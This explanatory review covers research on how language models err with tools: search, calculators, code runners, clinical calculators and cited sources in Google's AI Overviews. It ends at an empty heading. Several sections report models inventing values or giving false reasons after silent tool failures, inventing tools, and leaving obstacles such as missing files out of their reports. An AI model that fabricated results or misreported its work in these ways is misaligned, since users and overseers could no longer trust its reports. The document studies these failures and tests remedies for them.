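One question came from a BBC Hindi article that said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language maritime reports put the figure at 10–12%, and a model that found those reports based its answer on them. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

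An "error" here is a mismatch with the BBC article. The reports that give 10–12% may be accurate for another year or another definition of a sailor, so some of the 32.7% counted as errors may be true. They would still mislead a reader who wanted the article's figure.

The breakdown also depends heavily on one old, small model, GPT-4o-mini, which got 31% of its questions wrong and so produced about 43% of all the errors. Three language models categorized the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Retrieval is very probably the main problem, because the two search-related categories are so large together, but the split between them is less certain. The breakdown doesn't show whether the search engine or the model's query was at fault.

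### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions. In one case, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the question asked about the six survivors. One answer option repeated the article's description of the dead, six friends and three guides, which adds up to nine people rather than six. The model could also choose "Insufficient information to answer".

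On ordinary questions from the same service, the four models tested scored 88–96%. On the altered ones they did far worse:

| Model | Correct final answer | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing among the six options would give about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Search may make this worse, because a query based on the user's mistake tends to return pages that seem to fit it.

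Claude often noticed the mistaken premise and still picked a wrong option. The test counted a premise as noticed if the model flagged it in its reasoning, so a user who saw only the final choice might get no warning. Suzgun and colleagues wrote the mistaken premises deliberately, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary mistakes cause errors. They tested only in English and didn't test a remedy.

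### Questions written to defeat search

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of how a model handles bad search results. Researchers wrote questions for which Google returns either a mix of right and wrong answers or no right answer at all. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. It includes the 111 questions of Seal-0, which Pham and colleagues kept only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed them in 10 to 15 attempts with and without browsing.

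The models searched in two ways. Most of OpenAI's models used ChatGPT's built-in search. For the others, the software pasted Google results into the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Search | Seal-0, without | Seal-0, with | Seal-Hard, without | Seal-Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built in | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Built in | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
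| GPT-4.1 | Built in | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Built in | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Pasted | 0.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5, the newest large model in the comparison, gained 26 points from search on Seal-Hard, even though the questions are meant to make search fail. But Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, and they warn that it may have found them online. GPT-4.1's zero scores on Seal-0 result from how they chose the questions.

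DeepSeek-R1 lost half of its correct answers when it received search results, mostly on questions whose answers don't change. It got 26 of those 79 questions right from memory and 12 with search. Of the 64 questions whose answers change within about a year, it got 4 right from memory and 5 with search.

Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning over bad results can get a model caught up in misleading evidence. Their figures only weakly support this. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the drop from medium to high is only three questions.

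People found SealQA hard too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best of them scored 64%. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28%.

### When memory and documents disagree

DeepSeek-R1's losses show that a model with the right answer in memory can still answer wrongly when a search returns a wrong one. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou studied this conflict in *ClashEval* (2024) by altering documents, and found that the altered text could override a model's correct answer.

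Let u be the share of questions where the model's memory is wrong and the document is right, and v the share where the memory is right and the document is wrong. If the model follows the document with probability $f_u$ in the first case and $f_v$ in the second, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = f_u\,u - f_v\,v$$

A perfect model would have $f_u = 1$ and $f_v = 0$. A model that always follows the document has both at 1, which works well for fresh news, where its memory is usually wrong. If $u$ is 30% and $v$ is 5%, it gains 25 points. On old facts surrounded by misleading pages, $u$ might be 5% and $v$ 15%, and the model loses 10 points. This is probably why search can help a model a great deal on one test and hurt it on another.

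Chatbots also make errors when they override retrieved evidence with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues found that this caused 8.2% of the chatbots' errors. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, although that model was among the most accurate overall.

Pages that don't contain the answer can also do harm. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues found that strong models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the documents didn't contain enough to answer the question. Loosely related text can apparently make a model more willing to answer even when it lacks the information needed.

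SealQA offers a later, less direct test of this. On the 110 questions for which the search results should contain no correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 answered 23 correctly without search and 10 with it. Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more damage than conflicting ones, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both cases, 11.8 points with unhelpful results and 11.1 with conflicting ones. They also note that it declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models did, so some of its lost correct answers may have become abstentions rather than false answers.

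Search can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In BrowseComp, a 2025 test of facts that are hard to find on the web, models state how confident they are in each answer. The gap between that confidence and their actual accuracy is the calibration error. It rose with search in BrowseComp and in a Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1's error went from 59% without search to 65% with it. Either higher confidence or lower accuracy could explain the increase, but Kale's test, in which models became overconfident once they could search, suggests higher confidence.

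Better search tools help somewhat. On Seal-Hard, GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with pasted Google results, and 20.5% with the built-in search. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model to search works better than pasting in results, though the two search methods differed by only about 15 questions.

In another test, the models received a document that supports the correct answer, with all the misleading ones removed. GPT-4.1 reached 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Perfect filtering would more than double GPT-4.1's score, but the model would still fail on about half of the questions, because finding the right page is only part of the difficulty.

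### Tools that fail without saying so

Sometimes a tool returns no usable content. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,024 such cases in 16 invented settings, including a bank, a warehouse and a hospital. The user asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as an account balance. The software forces the model to call the tool, and every call, even a retry, returns the same unusable result.

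Some results carry an error status, such as a timeout. Others carry the status "ok", but the value is missing, outdated, cut off, blacked out or garbled (a balance of "#Zx!!", say). The model should report that the lookup failed. Sethi and colleagues count two kinds of dishonest response:

- **Fabrication:** the model presents a value without a warning, either by making one up or by repeating the unusable one.
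- **Unfaithful refusal:** the model withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as not being allowed to see account balances.

With $N_F$ and $N_U$ as the numbers of each in N trials,

$$\text{dishonest rate} = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

The main figures cover the 688 cases in which the tool's description promises the requested value. They come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction to base its answer on what the tool returns:

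| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Truncated response | OK | 3.5% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Missing field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated value | OK | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | OK | 45.3% |

Each rate is based on 86 cases. None of the 172 openly reported failures led to a dishonest answer, so the true rate for such failures is probably below 2%. The overall rate was 14.1%, and it was still 10.2% after Sethi and colleagues removed the instruction to rely on the tool, so that instruction can't be the whole cause.

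The 45.3% should be interpreted with care because repeating the placeholder counts as fabrication. A model that writes "The balance is [REDACTED]" has failed to explain the problem, but few users would believe a false number as a result. In the two worst categories, the tool returns something that a model could simply copy. An outdated value presented as current is more dangerous than a repeated placeholder, since nothing in the answer looks wrong.

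Developers rarely tell models what to do in these situations. Sethi and colleagues read the standard instructions in nine software packages for building agents, and none covered tools that fail or return unusable results. With the instructions from CrewAI, one of the nine, the dishonest rate was 24.7%, although that test used a somewhat different procedure.

The most effective remedy tested was a short addition to the instructions. It lists the kinds of result that count as failures and requires the model to write a line before answering that states whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, improving 92 of the 688 responses and making one worse. Telling the model to check the result without giving it a named way to report failure left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording.

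The line also helped with the instructions from three existing packages. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on cases held back for the final test. Software can also read the line. The model's answer was honest more than 99% of the time when it wrote FAILED, but it fabricated in almost half of its responses when it left the line out.

Every case in the benchmark is a failure, however, so a model that always wrote FAILED and declined to answer would get a perfect score. The results don't show how often the added line would make a model reject good data. A developer would need to test that on working tools before relying on the line. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having the software turn silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. Their results make this look promising, but they haven't tested it.

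### Accurate results described misleadingly

A tool can also work correctly but return a misleading description of its result. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One search tool returned at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The model had no access to the database or the code, so nothing indicated to it that 4,752 documents were missing.

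Jeffries compared misleading descriptions of this kind with repaired ones that stated the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions from both versions. In a separate test, the same three models acted as checkers. They saw the tool output along with a false answer that Jeffries had written, and judged whether the output supported it. The first two columns of figures show how often the models made unsupported claims, and the last two how many of 30 verdicts accepted the false answer:

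| What the output hid | Claims, misleading | Claims, repaired | Accepted, misleading | Accepted, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% | 30 | 0 |
| More results exist | 62% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| A page number is an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 | 0 |
| A number identifies a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% | 18 | 14 |

For the first three defects, new wording changed all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. Even a careful checker who sees only "Found 20 document(s)" cannot know that the archive holds thousands more. Checking an answer against the tool's output can reveal that the model misreported the output, but not that the output itself is wrong about what the tool did.

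Stronger checking works only if the checker has more information. Jeffries tested checkers on 46 false answers that models had given because of misleading wording. Checkers accepted 96% of them when asked whether the output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When they also received the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct.

Fixing the wording of the tool output hardly helped with the identification numbers. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link. Even when the document number was clearly labelled, only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that the scan number was missing. Most of the others gave the document number instead. This is the same insufficient-documents problem, here in current models that had only one short result to read. Almost every document number in the archive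 was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so the mistake would produce a working reference to the wrong scan.

All the cases came from one archive, and Jeffries chose defects already known to exist there or caught in an early draft. The size of the effect elsewhere will depend on how badly other tools describe their results. Some of the repaired wordings also included instructions for handling the new information, so the gains don't come from disclosure alone.

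Rewriting the output cut unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for three of the four defects and requires no change to the model. Jeffries also wrote a prompt that has a coding agent look for such defects in a system's source code. The coding agent found twelve new defects in the archive's software and others in two widely used open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw's developers have accepted a fix.

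### Invented tools

A model may also invent a tool and its result. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests based on 296 tools. In one test, the model has no tools and is asked something like "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" In the other, it has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it can't do what the user asks. Inventing a tool or using the irrelevant one counts as a hallucination.

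Yin and colleagues started with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it to reason with tools by reinforcement learning, a method called ReCall. As its scores on the training task rose, it hallucinated more:

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same model after ReCall training | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Hallucinations also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school maths problems, with no tools involved, so learning to call tools all the time may not fully explain the increase. Every such problem has an answer, so this training may have discouraged the model from abstaining, as rewarding only correct answers did in models trained to search.

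They also compared models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, without further training. All four rates went up with reasoning, but only the rise in Qwen3-8B's rate with an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%, is clearly larger than chance would explain. The same rate for the larger Qwen3-32B went from 46.6% to 50.7%, a difference of about 12 requests. The evidence that reasoning training can increase invented tool use is therefore much better than the evidence that reasoning at the time of answering does.

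Two attempts to repair the ReCall model had very different effects:

| | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The added instruction told the model not to use tools it hadn't been given. This is a weak test of prompting, which Yin and colleagues conclude isn't a viable solution. The instruction doesn't forbid misusing an available tool, which is the whole problem in the second test, and it doesn't tell the model what to do instead. The status line that worked for Sethi and colleagues does give the model an alternative, so it might do better here, though a small model trained this heavily might ignore it too.

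Preference training shows the model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. When the required tool was missing, the better response was to say so. The training also included cases where the tool was available and the better response was to use it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The model's score on tool tasks still fell by about a quarter.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often tools are missing. If one point of the score is worth one completed task, and an invented answer does as much harm as a completed task does good, the training does more good than harm once the required tool is missing in about a quarter of requests. Where an invented answer could do serious damage, the training would be worthwhile even if tools were missing much less often.

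Another approach is to catch bad calls before they run. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to identify bad calls from a model's hidden states as the model writes them. They designed it to detect calls to nonexistent tools, wrong tool choices, missing or invalid inputs, and output the model invented when it should have called a tool. It correctly classified 86% of calls by GPT-OSS-20B and 74% of calls by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

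Asking the model three times and checking whether its calls agree was more accurate than the classifier, at 95% and 94%, but slower. The classifier may not be useful at all for the Qwen model. The reported figures imply that only about 11% of Qwen's calls were wrong, so if both methods faced the same calls, approving every call would have been right about 89% of the time. Despite its higher accuracy, the agreement check caught fewer than half of Qwen's bad calls. Like ReAct's memory-first rule, it misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

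Much stronger models have a related problem, which is that they may leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If a user asks for a summary of five files and gets a fluent one based on four, every sentence in it may be true, and the user may have no reason to suspect a gap. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

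## Calculators and code

A calculator or code interpreter, unlike a search engine, gives the right output whenever its input is right, so the remaining errors come from how the model chooses the calculation, writes the call or uses the result.

GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school maths questions with large numbers, includes this one: a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so how many bolts does it take in total? A model might write either of these calls:

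- `2287720 + 2287720 / 2` returns 3431580, which is correct.
- `2287720 / 2` returns 1143860, which is only the white fibre.

The calculator runs both without an error message. The second result is exact, but it answers a different question and is two thirds too low. That error is far larger than the small errors Qwen3.5-2B made when it multiplied without the calculator.

Suppose a model sets up the calculation correctly with probability s. Let a be the probability that it then gets the arithmetic right by itself, and w the probability that it writes a working call and reports the result properly. Then

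$$P(\text{right without tool}) = s\,a, \qquad P(\text{right with tool}) = s\,w$$

The calculator helps only if w is larger than a, and even a perfect one can't raise accuracy above s. (This assumes that having a tool doesn't change s, which isn't always true.)

### Programs instead of worked solutions

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced program-aided language models in *PAL*. They had OpenAI's code-writing model Codex answer maths problems by writing a short Python program instead of a worked solution. A Python interpreter ran the program once and its output was the answer, so Codex could not miscopy it.

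They also created GSM-Hard. In the original set, GSM8K, half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, which makes the arithmetic much harder but leaves the method the same. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Codex | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
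| Program | 72.0 | 61.2 |

Programs gained 6 points over chain of thought with small numbers and 38 points with the large numbers in GSM-Hard. Programs still scored 11 points lower on GSM-Hard than with small numbers, and arithmetic errors can't explain the drop because the interpreter does the sums correctly. Large numbers may sometimes disrupt the reasoning itself. When Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought solutions, with and without a large number, the reasoning was nearly identical in only 16. Some questions may also have stopped making sense. If someone in the altered question gives away more apples than they own, the answer key lists a negative number of apples, and a response that points out the problem is marked wrong.

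Programs also helped with counting. When asked how many vegetables were in a list of furniture and food, Codex wrote down the vegetables with their quantities and had Python add them up. It scored 96.7% on such tasks, compared with 73.0% for chain of thought. But Codex still had to decide which items were vegetables, and if it left one out, Python's total would be wrong.

### Where the calculator removes the errors

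Wu and colleagues, who compared no tool, forced calls and free choice for web search, did the same for a calculator. Besides GSM-Hard, they used two sets of 1,000 pure multiplications. One has products of two to seven factors, each with up to four digits, and the other has squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the calculator and with a forced call:

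| Model | Products | Squares | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 100 | 81 → 100 | 72 → 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 → 100 | 11 → 100 | 66 → 64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 59 → 55 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 31 → 29 | 0 → 66 | 52 → 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 2 |

Pure multiplication needs no setup, so s is close to 1 and the scores measure a and w almost directly. The calculator removed nearly all errors for the top three models. Llama had the same working calculator but got every product wrong, including the 166 it had got right by itself.

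The scores without the calculator are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the 512-token limit on answers leaves little room for the long written calculations that reasoning models rely on.

On GSM-Hard, forced calls helped only GPT-5.5. GPT-OSS-120B got 70% of the questions right in at least one of the two conditions, so forced calls must have corrected its answers to about 4% of the questions and introduced errors in about 6%. For Mistral, they corrected 5% and introduced errors in 29%. The calculator made no mistakes, so the models must have written the wrong expression or misused the result. One likely reason is that a forced call makes a model write an expression before it has worked through the problem step by step.

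Mistral got practically no squares right by itself, so it would almost certainly make an error if it skipped the calculator. When it could choose whether to use the calculator, it did so on only 56% of squares and scored 35%, about half its score with forced calls.

### Clinical calculations

Doctors often use formulas to set doses. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for example, estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from a patient's age in years, weight in kilograms and blood creatinine in mg/dL:

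$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

A 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 has an estimated creatinine clearance of 80 ml per minute. If a model enters an old creatinine reading of 2.0 from his notes, the calculator returns 40, and the man may get too small a dose.

In 2025, Goodell and colleagues tested models on clinical calculations with several kinds of help. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, task-specific calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. The calculators did better than either document retrieval or a code runner alone.

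A ready-made calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, whereas a model with a code runner still has to recall the formula and one with retrieved documents still has to do the arithmetic. Knowing the formula seems to matter a lot. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 81.5% in an open-book test.

General-purpose tools gave more mixed results in *Medmarks* (2026), which gave open models a simple calculator and a restricted code runner and tested them on *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark with 55 clinical calculators. Some models, such as MiniMax M2, improved a lot, while others hardly changed or got worse. Those that got worse mostly either never used the tools or used them and still calculated the wrong answer. Some Qwen models received the correct result and then changed it.

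A model with access to the right calculator may not choose it. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 multiple-choice questions about which calculator suited a clinical situation. The best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 66.0% correctly, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. Newer models may well have closed this gap.

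Even with the right calculator, a model can supply the wrong values. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system that extracts values from notes and passes them to model-generated calculators. In one case, the system missed that a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had high cholesterol. These errors mainly affected scores that require clinical judgement, such as the HEART score for chest pain.

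Another error came from the generated calculator, which checked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote more than 2,000 clinical calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. When people checked 100 of them, the calculation was right in about 88%. Human-made calculators can be wrong too. The MedCalc-Bench audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, so the benchmark may have marked some correct answers wrong.

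*From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the earlier grading to 43.6%. Many answers that had previously passed apparently contained a mistake in one of these steps.

### The cost of a strict format

A tool call has to follow a format that software can read, usually JSON, which uses named fields and strict punctuation. In *Medmarks*, the Olmo 3 Instruct models had trouble formatting their calls consistently, and several other models formatted their final answers wrongly once they had tools. These errors reduced the number of correct answers, even though they had nothing to do with medicine or arithmetic.

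In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) tested whether models choose tools more accurately without JSON. They gave ten models 32 invented messages to a customer service or mental health assistant, and the models had to pick exactly the right set of tools for each message. The models were right 69.1% of the time with the usual structured calls, and 87.5% of the time when they instead wrote the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. GPT-5 gained less than average, going from 85.9% to 92.2%.

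JSON may not have caused the whole difference. The plain-language version also included instructions to think first and consider every tool on the list, and it separated choosing tools from answering the user. Either change could have helped by itself. The tools also took no inputs, so the test provides little evidence about calculator calls, which depend on correct inputs.

Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that requiring answers in JSON lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math problems by 27.3 percentage points compared with ordinary language, a result Johnson and colleagues cite. If this happens because the format leaves a model too little room to work through the problem, letting it reason in plain text before it writes the tool call should recover some of the lost accuracy.

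### When code replaces the argument

Some questions need an argument as well as a calculation. Suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. A program that tests the first 40 values finds a prime every time. The next value, n = 40, gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that stopped after 40 tests and answered "yes" would be wrong even though its code worked.

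Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this kind of shortcut, which they call tool-induced myopia. They collected 1,679 competition maths problems for which code is useful but can't supply the whole solution. Seven models tried 1,000 of these with and without a Python runner, and GPT-5 judged the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. The averages were:

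| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing from the solution | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Preferred by the judge | 52.4% | 47.6% |

Code helped o4-mini most, raising its accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4%. Across the models, arithmetic errors generally became rarer, while unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common. Code is therefore usually useful to someone who needs only the final number, but someone who needs a proof may get an unsupported claim, because the solution assumes that a pattern in the tested cases holds for all cases.

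The average decline in reasoning is small, and some of it may come from how Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured it. With code, the models solved more problems, and the additional ones were probably harder, which alone could increase the share of missing steps. A valid solution that uses a different method from the reference solution also appears to be missing steps.

The reported reasoning gap widened as models made more calls, but harder problems probably also need more calls. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit the pattern well. It ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet the judge preferred its solutions with code 58.6% of the time.

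Reading the solutions directly gives better evidence that the shortcut exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found the shortcut in 54.3% of them. It must be less common in general, since they picked these solutions for being suspicious.

One of two remedies tried on GPT-4.1 was an added sentence telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution by reasoning. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model reached without code.

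The other was preference training on pairs of solutions with the same answer, where the better solution reached it by reasoning and the worse one relied on the code's output. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose 0.6 points to 27.6%. A gain that small on 1,000 problems could easily be chance, so the training seems to have improved the written arguments without much effect on the answers.

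## Whether cited sources support the answer

Readers can check an answer based on a web search by opening the cited pages and seeing whether they support it. This is the closest equivalent to checking a calculation by rerunning the program, which anyone can do.

### Existence, support and truth

A cited source may not exist. It may exist but not back the claim. Or it may back the claim and be wrong itself.

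The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found cases where sources supported an AI-written summary but were themselves wrong. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that four of Google's AI-written summaries repeated false claims people had posted with the images on social media. Google explained that its visual search had found web pages and posts containing the false information, which was then used in the summaries.

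An answer can also cite real pages that don't support it. One Google summary stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller. The cited pages named the festival's own site and StubHub, but none mentioned AXS. The claim could still be true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from those pages.

A reference can fall between real and fabricated. PsyPost describes a study of 176 references written by an AI model, where the researchers needed a middle category for real sources with a wrong year, volume number or list of authors. Search can remove most faulty references and still leave many claims that their sources don't support, as it did on HalluHard's research questions.

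### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that back their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations back}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements. Six have one citation each, and five of those citations support their statements. Precision is 83%, because five of the six citations are correct, but recall is 50%, because the reader can verify only half of the statements. As with HalluHard's hallucination rate, a model could improve its precision by leaving doubtful statements uncited. Neither precision nor recall measures whether the statements are true, so an answer that accurately repeats a false blog post and cites it after every sentence scores 100% on both.

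### Google's AI Overviews

The largest recent audits cover AI Overviews, the summaries by Gemini that Google shows above ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each with the text of the pages the overview cited.

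The study found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with one another. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and only 42% of overviews had support for every claim.

The 11.0% may be too high because Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Another problem is that only 48% of claims on climate topics were supported, largely because weather forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

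The measured error rate could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. But only 20 of the 100 were verdicts of clear support, the label the model gave to 85% of all claims, and one of those 20 was wrong. With a sample that small, the model could have missed errors in several percent of claims.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and received 3,481 overviews. They used HallOumi, a small open model, to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

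HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, it classified 54 as supported, while human coders classified 67 that way. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of statements were supported, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
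| Searches | Trending topics, half of them sport | Health questions, 44 words on average |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| A claim has support if | any page cited in the overview backs it | a page cited for that statement backs it |
| Share with support | 89.0% | 56.7% |

The subject doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims on health, their best category (though it included only 74 overviews). The length of the questions probably explains some of it, but Agnoli and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they kept only the shorter questions. That leaves the judge and the rule for counting support. Under the more lenient rule, a claim with no link or the wrong link still passes if another page in the overview supports it. That rule measures whether the answer came with adequate evidence. The stricter rule is closer to what readers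 find when they click the link next to a sentence. Running both judges on the same overviews would show how much each difference matters.

Statements without a link make the health results worse. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting these as statements that need one gives an approximate recall of

$$\frac{0.567 \times 12{,}175}{12{,}175 + 4{,}996} \approx 40\%$$

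where 12,175 is the number of cited statements that HallOumi could check and 4,996 the number of uncited ones. A reader who relied on the links could therefore verify about two in five factual statements. (This leaves out 2,618 statements for which at least one cited page was unreadable.)

### Better answers with worse citations

Poor citations don't necessarily mean false answers. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01), and the 320 that cited nothing scored about the same as the rest. HallOumi's mistakes may have hidden a weak relationship, but a strong one should still have been visible in more than 3,000 overviews.

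The accuracy results depend on how specific the check is. On a general criterion, 93.4% of overviews contained no factual error. But for 2,065 overviews, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as a recommendation for blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. At least one such claim appeared in 22.2% of these overviews, including some that had passed the general check.

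An analysis by the AI company Oumi, which makes HallOumi, suggests that accuracy and support can even move in opposite directions. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, once with Gemini 2 writing the overviews and once with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully back rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all searches with an answer that was both correct and verifiable from its links:

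| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links back it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links don't fully back it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Google objects that the analysis used one AI model to grade another, on an old benchmark with known errors, and that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. The comparison with human coders suggests that Google is partly right about the grader, and the true share of unverifiable answers is probably lower than reported. But a strict grader explains a high share more easily than it explains a rise from one model to the next. The share may have risen because Gemini 3 answers more from memory, or because Google attaches links differently. A different kind of test is needed to tell whether a cited page influenced an answer at all.

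Citing more reputable sources probably wouldn't solve the problem on its own. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with whether they supported its claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots struggled at fact-checking even though nearly 99% of the sources they cited were generally credible.

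### Chatbots and the news

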